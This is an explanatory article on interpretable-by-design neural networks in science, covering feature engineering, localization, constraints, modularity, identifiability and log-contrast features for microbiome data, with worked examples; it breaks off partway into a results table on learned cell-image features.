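# Interpretable-by-design neural networks for scientific discovery: feature engineering, localization, constraints and modularity

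## What it means to build interpretability into a network

An interpretable-by-design neural network is built so that its intended users can understand its weights and parts without a separate explanation method. This matters most in science, where researchers often want more than a good prediction. For example, a biologist who trains a network to predict disease from a patient's gut bacteria would also like to know which bacteria the prediction depends on. With an ordinary network, the biologist gets the prediction but can't easily tell from thousands or millions of weights which bacteria mattered.

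### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in measurements, such as the activity of each gene in a tissue sample, and returns a prediction. Between the two lie one or more hidden layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With one hidden layer, the whole computation fits on two lines:

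h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

o = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are the biases, σ is the nonlinear function, h holds the values of the hidden units, and o is the output.

A network's weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known answers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, until the network fits the data. Nothing in this procedure favors weights that a person can interpret.

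Without σ, the two lines would reduce to a single weighted sum, and so would a hundred layers. A single weighted sum is easy to read but cannot represent much. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a program that sorts small pictures of clothes by giving each of 784 pixels a fixed weight. A pixel's brightness then has the same effect on the sum whatever surrounds it, although a bright pixel may belong to a sleeve or a handbag strap, and only its neighbours show which. Such a model cannot even compute the exclusive-or of two binary inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

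A network with two hidden units can compute the exclusive-or of two binary inputs. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give 0, and the other two combinations give 1. This network is simple enough to follow by hand, and it already shows why weights are hard to read. Both hidden units give x₁ a weight of +1, but switching x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is 1. No single number in the network gives the effect of x₁, because the effect depends on which hidden units are active. A network with thousands of units has too many combinations of active units to list.

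The weights that produce a given function are not unique either. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged. With ReLU, one can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten, divide its outgoing weight by ten, and get the same output for every input. Doing this to h₁ above raises the weight of x₁ to 10 in h₁ but leaves it at 1 in h₂, so a reader who assumed that larger weights matter more would be misled. Reordering the hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

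Training adds more serious differences. The error has several local minima, so the particular solution that training reaches is usually hard to reproduce (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019, *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*). A different random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, can lead to a different function that fits the data about as well.

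### Reading a model and explaining one

The simplest readable model is a straight line, y = a + bx. If x is fertilizer and y is crop yield, then b is the yield the model adds for each extra unit of fertilizer. The b that a reader sees is the same number the model uses to compute its prediction. *A Field Guide to Scientific XAI* (Quinn, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the line to illustrate a model that a scientist can inspect directly, where XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence.

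A model can be more flexible than a line and keep this property. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which researchers used a generalized additive model to predict the risk of death for 14,199 pneumonia patients from 46 features. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus some terms for pairs of features, and each of these pieces can be plotted separately. When the researchers looked at the pieces, they found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patients with asthma had in fact survived more often, because they had received aggressive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit first would have given these patients low priority. Testing the model's accuracy on more data from the same hospitals probably would not have exposed the problem, because the pattern would have held there too.

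In post hoc explanation, the scientist first trains whatever network predicts best, then applies a separate method to explain it. One common method fits a small linear model that imitates the network and reads the imitation's coefficients. This is convenient because it works off the shelf, even on a network that somebody else trained, but the imitation may not reflect how the original works. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well a model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. A post hoc method leaves predictive accuracy unchanged, but its descriptive accuracy is uncertain. Designing for interpretability ensures descriptive accuracy, but it sometimes lowers predictive accuracy and takes more work. Quinn and colleagues warn that the design may become a research project of its own.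 Researchers still dispute which approach to prefer and how much predictive accuracy is lost by designing for interpretability.

Even a linear model needs careful interpretation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, where the coefficient on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Lipton adds that a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A model with a simple form is therefore readable only if its inputs are meaningful and there are few enough of them.

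### Four ways to remove opacity

Quinn and colleagues define a transparent model as one whose mathematical operations "align with the nature of human-scale reasoning". Such a model is also interpretable if its intended user can get the interpretation they want from it in a given context. On this view, interpretability depends on the user as well as the model. For example, a network that reports ratios between bacterial species may be interpretable to a microbiologist but not to a patient.

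Other writers use the same words differently. Roscher and colleagues call a method transparent if its designer can describe and motivate how it works. In that sense, the model of an ordinary neural network is transparent because its structure can be written down mathematically. Quinn and colleagues would call the same network opaque, so readers have to check which meaning each paper uses.

Quinn and colleagues trace opacity to the data and the model. The data contribute when there are too many inputs, when the inputs mean nothing individually, or when the model treats all samples alike even though different things matter in different samples. Feature engineering and localization address these problems. The model contributes when its operations are too many or too complicated to follow, which constraint and modularity address.

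Feature engineering turns raw measurements into inputs that have meaning in the field of study. For example, adding up the activity of all the genes in a biological pathway replaces a long list of readings with one score for the pathway.

Localization lets the model's interpretable coefficients differ from sample to sample; the term does not refer to position in space. For example, the prediction for one patient may depend on bacteria that barely affect the prediction for another.

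Constraints restrict the values of a network's weights or the connections it can have. For example, they may allow only a few connections, or only those recorded in a database of known biology. A hard constraint holds whatever the weights are, while a soft constraint adds a penalty for violations, which a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh.

A modular network has separate parts, each with its own sub-task and readable output. A network that analyses video might have one module for how an object looks and another for how it moves, and combine their outputs at the end.

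Most real designs combine several of these approaches, and Quinn and colleagues provide a workflow and a reporting template for doing so. Combining them is nearly unavoidable. For example, localization tends to need feature engineering first, because coefficients that vary from patient to patient are of little use if nobody understands the inputs they apply to.

### Global and local interpretation

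Localization rests on the distinction between global and local, which applies to every kind of interpretation. A global interpretation holds for the whole population of samples, while a local one holds for only some of them, often just one. Quinn and colleagues illustrate the difference with the equation y = x + xz. Both x and z matter globally, but z has no influence in a sample where x is 0, and each unit of z adds 10 to y in a sample where x is 10.

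In the exclusive-or network, the effect of x₁ averages to zero over the four possible inputs, so a global summary based on that average would make x₁ look irrelevant. A local interpretation would correctly give an effect of +1 or −1, depending on x₂.

Both post hoc explanations and models that are readable by design can be local or global. A linear model fitted to imitate a network is a post hoc explanation, which is local if fitted around one patient and global if fitted to all patients. Among models readable by design, a straight line is global, and a network that produces separate coefficients for each patient is local.

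### Other ways to divide the field

Quinn and colleagues wrote their framework as a guide for bioinformatics, the computational study of biological data, and their examples include genes, microbes and RNA splicing. The four concepts apply fairly easily to other sciences, but they are one of several classifications, and the others set different boundaries between categories.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort designs by the form of explanation that the user receives. Their survey has five families. Attribution-based networks give each input a share in the prediction. Function-based networks consist of formulas that a person can inspect, and some of them recover physical equations such as Coulomb's law. Concept-based networks first predict properties that people have names for, and then predict the answer from those properties.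 Prototype-based networks compare each new case with typical examples learned in training, and rule-based networks reason with logical rules or decision trees. Some familiar designs land in quite different places under the two schemes:

| Design | Quinn and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway scores computed before training | Feature engineering | No family; the survey covers network structure only |
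| Attention and self-explaining networks, which weight the inputs afresh for each sample | Localization | Attribution |
| Lasso, a penalty that drives many weights to zero | Constraint | Attribution |
| Additive models | Constraint | Attribution |
| Networks that learn typical examples | Modularity | Prototype |
| Decision trees and logical operations | Constraint | Rule |

The difference is clearest in the attribution family. Ji and colleagues write many of its members with one formula, f(x) = α₁(x)x₁ + … + α_N(x)x_N + φ₀, in which φ₀ is a constant and each coefficient α may depend on the whole input x. If the coefficients are the same for every sample, the formula is an ordinary linear model. The designs also differ in how they constrain the coefficients. Attention makes them non-negative and has them sum to one. Lasso limits the sum of their absolute values. The original self-explaining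 network pushes each coefficient towards the sensitivity of the output to that input. Ji and colleagues' survey treats letting the coefficients vary and limiting them as settings of a single formula, whereas Quinn and colleagues treat them as separate decisions, the first being localization and the second constraint.

Concept-based networks, by contrast, have their own family in the survey but no heading in the earlier framework. They would presumably count as modularity there, with one module for the concepts and another for the answer.

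The survey's scheme suits someone who already knows what kind of explanation they want and can go straight to the relevant family. A scientist with a dataset and a model they can't interpret is probably better served by the scheme from Quinn and colleagues, because its four concepts describe things to change, including changes to the data before building a network.

Murdoch and colleagues offered an earlier list that resembles the four concepts: sparsity, modularity, two kinds of feature engineering (by experts and by algorithm), and simulatability, which means that a person can work through the entire model in their head. They count additive models as modular because each curve can be read independently, whereas Quinn and colleagues count them as constrained. The earlier list has no design category for coefficients that vary between samples. Murdoch and colleagues place the interpretation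 of single predictions among post hoc methods and attention under modularity.

The newest scheme, from *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), sorts designs by what they guarantee. It sets three conditions: each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user, the output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them simply enough for the user to follow. Linear models do poorly on these conditions because they assume that their inputs are already meaningful concepts, which pixels and raw text are not. Barbiero and colleagues compared more than fifty methods and found none whose architecture guaranteed the shared meaning, though some encouraged it with a penalty during training.

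## From a readable model to a claim about nature

A hospital that uses a neural network to find patients at risk needs accurate predictions for new patients who resemble those it was trained on, while a scientist wants to use the network to learn about the disease itself. Quinn and colleagues call this second use scientific XAI, which means describing how the natural world behaves by describing how a model behaves.

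Mistakes in a model are harder to catch when scientists use it to learn about nature. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) contrast the scientist with an auditor, who compares a model with existing facts or standards. Doctors recognized that the effect of asthma in the pneumonia model was odd because they already knew that asthma endangers pneumonia patients. An equally misleading weight on a little-studied gene could pass for a discovery. They therefore recommend several rounds of auditing before anyone uses a model to draw conclusions about nature.

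### Four premises

Suppose a network predicts a bowel disease from gene activity, and one of its hidden units has the label "inflammation". After training, this unit has the largest weight in the final layer. To conclude that inflammation matters in the disease, a biologist needs four premises:

1. Grounding: the unit labelled "inflammation" does represent inflammation.
2. Faithfulness: the unit and its weight do produce the prediction.
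3. Identifiability: the data and the design allow only this reading, so no equally good fit gives inflammation a small weight.
4. Correspondence: the model's structure matches the process in the patient, so a large weight in the model means a large influence in the body.

The label is not evidence of grounding. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so the unit may come to encode any information that improves them, and Barbiero and colleagues found no architecture that rules this out. Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Some units do have a clear meaning. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) gives the example of image networks whose first layer learns to detect edges, but notes that the layers of an ordinary network fitted to nuclear binding energies match no physical constant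 or process. To test grounding, the biologist could compare the unit's value with a laboratory measure of inflammation in patients whose data were not used to train the network.

To test faithfulness, the biologist could hold the unit at its average value and see how much the predictions change. They may barely change, because the unit hardly varies between patients or because other connections carry the same information. The large weight would then be a poor guide to how the network works. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) consider it unclear how far attention weights reflect the underlying computation, though researchers often read them as a record of what a network relied on.

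Identifiability and correspondence are harder to establish, because a model can fail on either while making excellent predictions.

### Equal predictions from different weights

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every sample, and the outcome is always three times their common value. A linear model can fit these data perfectly with the weights (3, 0), (0, 3), (1.5, 1.5) or infinitely many others. When both inputs are 2, for example, each of these models predicts 6. But the weights (3, 0) imply that only x₁ matters, (0, 3) that only x₂ does, and (1.5, 1.5) that they matter equally. Only samples in which the inputs differ can distinguish the models, so more data of the same kind would not help. If x₁ and x₂ are the activities of two genes that always switch on together, a biologist could get such samples by disabling one gene.

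A penalty on the weights may hide the problem. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3 for all three models, so the tie remains. The elastic net also penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 9 for (3, 0) and (0, 3) but 4.5 for (1.5, 1.5), so it splits the weight equally. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) points out that the elastic net always has a single solution, and *A Component Lasso* (2013) treats equal weights for identical inputs as a desirable property. A biologist who uses the elastic net will get the same answer every time, but the equal split comes from the penalty, and the data are still consistent with one gene having the whole effect.

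Inputs are rarely exact duplicates, but near-duplicates cause much the same trouble. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) reports several different solutions on almost every dataset it examines, and their accuracy on held-out data typically varied by only about 1%.

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested many methods on public datasets. For each prediction task, they drew 100 random training sets, refitted the models and compared the resulting rankings of the most important inputs. The rankings were less stable than the predictions. On one genomic dataset, the average overlap between rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.9 for one method and below 0.3 for every other. More accurate models did not have more stable rankings, and simple models were not reliably more stable than complex ones.

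Part of this instability is ordinary sampling error, since every training set was different. Refitting a network on the same data with new random seeds would remove that part. Stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the elastic net's equal split is perfectly stable but may still be wrong about both genes.

### A correct weight on an irrelevant factor

A reading can be grounded, faithful and identifiable and still mislead. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a small example. A scientist wants to know a signal s but can measure only x₁ = s + d, the signal plus a disturbance, and x₂ = d, the disturbance alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two inputs look equally important. Yet if s and d are unrelated, x₂ by itself contains no information about s. Statisticians call an input like x₂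 a suppressor.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen in medicine. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so an accurate model may correct for the patient's age by giving it a weight. A reader could easily conclude that age affects the disease. Removing age would make the predictions worse, so the usual test of faithfulness would seem to support that conclusion, even though the model uses age only to correct the blood pressure measurement.

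Haufe and colleagues apply this argument to simple models as well as to post hoc methods. In their view, even a linear model has no unambiguous interpretation unless we know how its data arose. If x₁ and x₂ were independent, the same weights would mean each input supplied its own information about the outcome.

One partial check is the covariance between each input and the model's output, which measures how much they rise and fall together. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes this check and shows that it gives a suppressor no importance. In the example above, the output equals s, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ scores zero. In the example with duplicated inputs, x₁ and x₂ get equal scores whatever the model's weights. The check can identify which inputs go with the predicted outcome, but not which of them are responsible for it. Evidence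 of correspondence has to come from outside the fitted model, either from knowledge of how the measurements work, from established theory, or from an experiment that changes the factor.

### A short formula and an understood mechanism

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that interpretability in the physical sciences should mean a connection to established theory. They focus mainly on programs that search data for equations, for example by choosing a few terms from a library of candidates. They classified sixteen papers on such methods by what "interpretable" meant in each. All sixteen relied on the formula being short, and only two also relied on its terms having a physical meaning.

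Rowan and Doostan imagine a beam fixed at one end. A force F pushes on the free end and moves it by a distance u, and a program finds the formula u = λ₁F − λ₂F², where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. An engineer would recognize the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as stiffening at large deflections. The engineer would also distrust the formula for forces above λ₁/(2λ₂), where it implies that pushing harder bends the beam less. If F were instead hours of study and u a test score, the formula would be just as short, but it would no longer be clear what the two terms represent or whether the downturn is real. The engineer could interpret the formula only because engineers already knew how beams behave.

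Rowan and Doostan make the same point with an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a fluid. Some of its terms describe how the substance moves with the flow, spreads out, and reacts chemically. Another term, λ₄|∂c/∂x|c, is also short but corresponds to no familiar process. By contrast, a published formula for the energy stored in a stretched elastic material contains a complicated mix of logarithms and exponentials. Rowan and Doostan still consider it interpretable, because mechanics already uses a quantity that links deformation to stored energy.

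Rowan and Doostan therefore call a learned model interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical part of a model that they can derive. Kepler's laws of planetary motion did not meet this standard until Newton derived them some seventy years later. Rowan and Doostan accept that, by this definition, newly discovered basic principles are never interpretable. They still see value in short formulas because somebody may one day derive one from known principles, as Newton did, which is unlikely to happen with the formula of a deep network.

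Quinn and colleagues' definition depends instead on the intended user, so Kepler's laws would qualify at once for an astronomer who wanted to describe orbits. The best argument for this definition is that it works in fields that have no basic principles to derive a model from. For example, no theory predicts which gut bacteria accompany a given disease, but a microbiologist can still use a ratio between two species to choose the next experiment.

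The best argument for Rowan and Doostan's definition is that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a model corresponds to nature. The microbiologist could get a clear and welcome interpretation from a model that fails all four premises, whereas a derivation from established principles is independent evidence of correspondence. But their definition is oddly permissive about opaque models. Under it, the energy formula would count as interpretable even if it were a large ordinary network, because the network as a whole would have a known role. Yet a reader could learn almost nothing from the network's weights about how the energy depends on the deformation.

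Gambhir and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining two terms. They call a model interpretable if people can understand its structure, and explainable if people can also connect it to knowledge of the subject. A scientific discovery needs both. For example, physicists describe the density of dark matter halos with simple empirical curves. They know how each parameter changes the curve, but they cannot explain why the density follows it. Roscher and colleagues similarly hold that interpretations become an explanation only with the help of domain knowledge. This usage seems the clearest of the three, since people can understand a network long before they know whether their interpretation fits the science.

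### Questioning the whole model

Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that scientists can learn much from the individual parts of most networks. In a traditional scientific model, every variable, relation and parameter stands for something in the world, a property they call elementwise representationality. They propose to analyze the model as a whole because ordinary networks lack this property.

In their example, a researcher wants to know how students' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics. A linear model predicts 0.77 more points in mathematics for each extra point in Portuguese, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the recorded facts about each student reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights measures this relationship. The researcher therefore averages the network's predictions for students at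 each Portuguese grade. The resulting curve shows a strong relationship for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Few students have grades outside that range, so the estimates there are very uncertain.

The general procedure has five steps. The researcher states the question mathematically, shows that a perfect predictor could help answer it, chooses a calculation that extracts the answer, estimates the answer from data, and works out the uncertainty.

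This approach changes the four premises. Only the inputs and the outcome need grounding, because nobody reads the hidden units. Faithfulness is no longer a concern, because the calculation uses the model's own predictions. The answer to the question must be identifiable, but the weights need not be. In the example with duplicated inputs, all three models give an expected outcome of 6 when x₁ is 2. If x₁ were 2 and x₂ were 0, the model with weights (3, 0) would predict 6, the one with (0, 3) would predict 0, and the one with (1.5, 1.5) would predict 3. The data contain no sample with those input values.

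Freiesleben and colleagues also require that the model fit well and that the answer come with an error estimate covering both the fitted model and the limited data used to query it. Their estimate assumes that the learning procedure is right on average, which they admit nobody can test. An argument from a readable weight still needs a similar estimate, because a large weight is weak evidence if it would shrink to almost zero in a new sample.

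### Association, mechanism and cause

Two quantities are associated if knowing one helps predict the other. The first causes the second if changing the first would change the second. A mechanism is the series of steps by which a cause has its effect. Scientists can know a cause without knowing its mechanism. For example, they may know that disabling a gene stops a disease but not yet know why.

Without an experiment, a readable weight can support a claim of association if the model fits well and the weight is identifiable. The claim is that the input improves the prediction when the other inputs are also available. The presence of the other inputs matters for a suppressor, which improves the prediction only in combination with them.

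A weight does not normally support a causal claim. Freiesleben and colleagues explain why using the "ladder of causation", a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations. For example, the data on grades can show that students who do well in Portuguese also tend to do well in mathematics. The next rung covers interventions, such as whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades. The top rung covers things that did not happen, such as whether a particular student would have done better with early tutoring. Networks trained to predict outcomes from observed data generally learn only associations, and they may even predict a cause from its effects. Haufe and colleagues mention a genetic condition that affects behavior. A model could correctly give the behavior a large weight when predicting the condition, but treating the behavior would not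 change anyone's genes.

Freiesleben and colleagues list some exceptions, all of which depend on information beyond the model's weights. Scientists can interpret a model causally if the inputs cause the outcome and have no causal connections with one another. They can also estimate a causal effect from observations if they have measured the right background factors, usually those that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. Finally, they can train the model partly on data from experiments in which researchers intervened.

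Inferring a mechanism is even harder, because a short formula may hide complicated processes. Rowan and Doostan point out that scientists knew the simple laws of ideal gases for decades without learning from them how molecules behave. A weight can support a mechanism that theory already describes, as the second term of the beam formula supports stiffening. Without such a theory, a readable weight can only suggest which factor to test next.

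## Feature engineering and the meaning of the inputs

A readable weight is only as informative as its input, and the inputs in raw scientific data are often hard to interpret. For example, a bacterium's share of a stool sample can fall even as its population grows, if other bacteria grow faster.

A model's features are its inputs. Suppose a table holds each patient's readings for 20,000 genes, with one column per gene. Feature selection keeps some of the columns unchanged, such as those for the 50 genes that vary most. Feature engineering computes new columns, such as one score per biological pathway. Representation learning also computes new columns, but a training algorithm determines how to calculate them. Sidak, Schwarzerová and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data*, mention a network that condensed almost 500,000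 biological measurements per sample into 128 numbers. Quinn and colleagues include representation learning in "feature engineering", which they divide into knowledge-driven and automatic kinds.

Selection cannot replace either kind. It shortens the list of inputs, but the 50 most useful pixels in an image are still pixels.

### Features built from existing knowledge

A pathway is a set of genes whose products work together on one task in the cell. To score it, a biologist takes the list P of its genes from a database, looks up the activity x_g of each gene g in a sample, and adds the readings:

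s = Σ x_g, over all genes g in P

If the pathway has three genes with readings of 2, 5 and 3, its score is their sum, 10. A linear model that gives this score a weight w in effect gives each gene the weight w. Using the score therefore assumes that a one-unit increase in any gene's reading has the same effect, in both size and direction. A gene that shuts the pathway down would raise the score just like one that drives it, and a gene with readings in the thousands would dominate the score unless the biologist rescaled the readings first. Some genes also belong to several pathways, so the pathways' scores overlap and it is harder to tell which pathway should get the weight.

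Single DNA letters are as hard to interpret as single pixels, so Quinn and colleagues suggest converting them into codons. Cells translate a gene into protein three letters at a time, and each triplet, or codon, specifies an amino acid or marks the end of the protein. The sequence ATGGCA becomes ATG and GCA, which stand for methionine and alanine. Starting one letter later would give TGG, which stands for tryptophan, so the conversion requires knowing where the gene begins.

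Physicists have long combined measurements so that their units cancel. The Reynolds number of a fluid in a pipe is ρvL/μ, where ρ is the fluid's density, v its speed, L the pipe's diameter and μ the fluid's viscosity. Doubling the speed and halving the diameter leaves the number unchanged, and so does switching from metres to feet. Flow tends to be smooth at low values and turbulent at high ones. A network that received the four measurements separately would have to learn this combination from the data.

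### Features found by an algorithm

Often nobody has defined the right quantity in advance. No database lists the groups of bacteria that tend to flourish together in a particular set of patients, for example. Non-negative matrix factorization looks for such groups in the data. Write the data as a table X, with one row per sample and one column per measurement. The analyst picks a number of factors, and an algorithm searches for two smaller tables, without negative entries, whose product is close to X:

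X ≈ WH

Each row of H lists how much of each measurement one factor contains, and each row of W lists how much of each factor one sample contains. The algorithm typically starts from random values and adjusts W and H in turn to shrink the squared difference between X and WH.

Suppose three samples have the gene readings (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (2, 2, 3). The factors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reproduce them exactly when combined in the amounts (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). Each sample now has two features instead of three, one for a pair of genes that rise together and one for the remaining gene. A person names each factor after the measurements that dominate it. On real data, a different number of factors or different starting values can produce different factors, so a name that fits one run may not fit the next.

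A neural network can also learn features while it trains for its main task. The designer inserts a bottleneck, a hidden layer with only a few units, and all the information about a sample has to pass through it. Training shapes these units to keep whatever helps the prediction, which may not be anything the field has a name for. In *Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Learning Interpretable Features*, Melchior (2022) makes this point about learned features in general and adds that a network typically learns hundreds of them, while people can hold about seven items in working memory.

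Quinn and colleagues recommend keeping the raw inputs if they already have a meaning, building features from knowledge if the field has defined the quantity of interest, and learning features only if neither applies. Engineering features can also improve accuracy on small datasets, which may contain too few samples for a network to learn useful features.

### When the inputs are proportions

Data on gut bacteria need feature engineering even though every column is already named after a microbe. A sequencing machine reads a limited number of DNA fragments from a stool sample, however many bacteria were in it, so its counts are compositional, meaning that they measure only each bacterium's share of the total.

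Suppose a gut contains three bacterial species with abundances a = 4, b = 10 and c = 6. The total is 20, so their proportions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If c grows to 26 and the others stay the same, the total doubles to 40 and the proportions become 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65. The first two proportions have halved, although a and b did not change. The review *Use of Fecal Sampling for Assessing Probiotic Effects on the Gut Microbiome* (2026) points out that a species can even decline in number while its share rises, because the total has fallen by a larger fraction.

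Analysts often rescale the data to undo this effect. Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *DeepCoDA*, object that rescaling depends on assumptions nobody can test, for example that most of the bacteria stayed the same. They use ratios instead. The ratio a/b is 0.4 before and after c grows, whether one computes it from abundances or from proportions. Ratios can also involve more than two bacteria. With the original values and natural logarithms:

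log(√(4 × 10) / 6) = log 1.054 = 0.053

log(√(0.2 × 0.5) / 0.3) = log 1.054 = 0.053

The expression log(√(ab)/c) equals ½ log a + ½ log b − log c. Its coefficients, ½, ½ and −1, add up to zero. Any weighted sum of logarithms with this property is a log-contrast:

z = β₁ log x₁ + … + β_D log x_D, where β₁ + … + β_D = 0

To see why the total always cancels, let n_d be the absolute abundance of bacterium d and T the total, so that x_d = n_d/T. Then:

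z = Σ β_d log(n_d/T) = Σ β_d log n_d − (Σ β_d) log T = Σ β_d log n_d

The term with T disappears because the coefficients β_d sum to zero. If the coefficients were instead 1, 1 and −1, which sum to one, the abundances would give 1.90 and the proportions −1.10. The difference of 3.00 is log 20, the logarithm of the total.

*Regression models for compositional data* (Combettes, 2019) traces regression on log-contrasts to earlier work on experiments with mixtures. One version divides every component by a chosen reference component. According to *Robust Log-Contrast Regression for High-Dimensional Compositional Microbiome Data with Outliers* (2026), the zero-sum condition has the advantage of treating all components equally. Microbiologists can now fit sparse log-contrast models, which use only some of the bacteria, with the software described in *Sparse regression, classification, and microbial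 network estimation in QIIME2* (2026).

Log-contrasts are also robust to some measurement errors. *Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments* (2019) models sequencing bias as a fixed factor for each microbe that multiplies its true relative abundance, because DNA is easier to extract from some microbes than from others. Taking logarithms turns these factors into additive constants, which shift a given log-contrast by the same amount in every sample. Differences between samples are therefore unaffected, provided the factors are fixed. A laboratory with a different procedure would have a different shift, so pooling its data with data from other laboratories could create a spurious difference.

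Zeros are harder to handle, because log 0 is undefined and sequencing often fails to detect a microbe. Analysts replace zeros with a small number, but they disagree about how small. Half a count is a traditional choice, while *Prevalence aware feature selection improves biomarker identification in microbiome studies* (2026) adds 10⁻¹⁰. In a sample with 10,000 counts, half a count is a proportion of 0.00005. Its natural logarithm is −9.9, compared with −23.0 for 10⁻¹⁰. If an undetected microbe has a coefficient of 1, this arbitrary choice could change the log-contrast by 13, whereas a real doubling of a microbe's abundance changes it by only 0.7.

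A log-contrast also cannot show whether the bacteria in the numerator increased or those in the denominator decreased, so researchers need another measurement to find out. *Microbiome confounders and quantitative profiling challenge predicted microbial targets in colorectal cancer* (2024) combined sequencing with direct counts of the microbial cells in 589 samples. The total cell count did not differ significantly between the diagnosis groups, which the sequencing data alone could not have shown.

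### How proportions mislead a readable model

Quinn, Nguyen and colleagues simulated data to test how a readable model behaves when it receives proportions instead of absolute abundances. They needed a simulation to compare the two because real sequencing data lack the absolute abundances. They generated abundances for 1,000 samples in two classes, then divided each sample by its total. In one dataset, three of four gut bacteria multiply and cause a disease. The other, simplified to ten features, imitates a mutation that makes a cell produce far more of 90% of its gene transcripts and leaves 10% unchanged. The assumption that most features stay the same would be badly wrong for this second dataset.

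They fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to each version of the data. With absolute abundances, the model correctly gave zero weight to the feature that never changed and large weights to features that did. With proportions, the unchanged feature had a large weight, and those other weights fell to zero.

For example, suppose a healthy gut has 10 units of each of four bacteria, and a sick one has 10, 30, 30 and 30. The proportions are 0.25 each in the healthy gut, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 in the sick one. The first bacterium's share drops by 0.15, while the others rise by only 0.05 each. Because the lasso penalizes large weights, it favors the first bacterium, which can separate the two guts with the smallest weight even though its amount didn't change.

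The resulting model predicts well, and its weight faithfully reflects its reliance on that proportion. But a reader who takes the weight to be about the bacterium's abundance will draw the wrong conclusion. A log-contrast would have the same value for both versions of the data, so it could not produce the swap. Even so, the ratio of the constant bacterium to one of the others would fall to a third, just as if the constant one had shrunk.

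In both simulations, total abundance differs greatly between the classes, so they show that the swap can happen but not how often. Karwowska, Aasmets and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of data transformation and model selection on feature importance*, analyzed more than 8,500 real samples from 24 datasets. They prepared the inputs in eight ways, including proportions, several log-ratios and the presence or absence of each microbe. They then trained three kinds of model and ranked the microbes with SHAP, a post hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs.

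Most of the transformations gave similar accuracy, though two of the log-ratio transformations did worse. The rankings of microbes differed much more. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, only about half of the top 25 microbes for presence-or-absence inputs were also in the top 25 for abundance-based inputs. Common gut bacteria ranked higher when the inputs were proportions than when they recorded only presence or absence.

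Nobody knows the correct ranking for these patients, so the result does not show which transformation is best. Some disagreement is also legitimate, because a microbe's presence and its share of the community are different properties. A scientist who reports a list of important microbes should therefore state what the inputs represented.

### Learned features from images of cells

Soelistyo and Lowe, in *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning* (2024), tried to learn meaningful features from microscope images. Their models classified cells as being in metaphase, when the chromatin (the material containing the cell's DNA) lines up sharply before division, or in interphase, when it is spread through the nucleus. They kept a tenth of their 8,021 labelled images for testing.

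They first trained an autoencoder on about 2.1 million unlabelled images of 64 by 64 pixels. One network, the encoder, compressed each image into 32 numbers, and another, the decoder, rebuilt the image from them. A penalty on statistical dependence between the numbers encouraged each to capture a separate property. They then trained ten sparse classifiers on the 32 numbers, repeatedly removing each classifier's weakest connections and growing new ones. All ten ended up using the same four numbers. Finally, they used symbolic regression, in which a program mutates and selects formulas, to find a short formula for the cell's state from those four.

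The averages over ten models of each kind were as follows, where formula size counts the symbols needed to write out the classifier:

| Model | Weights in classifier | Formula size | Test accuracy |
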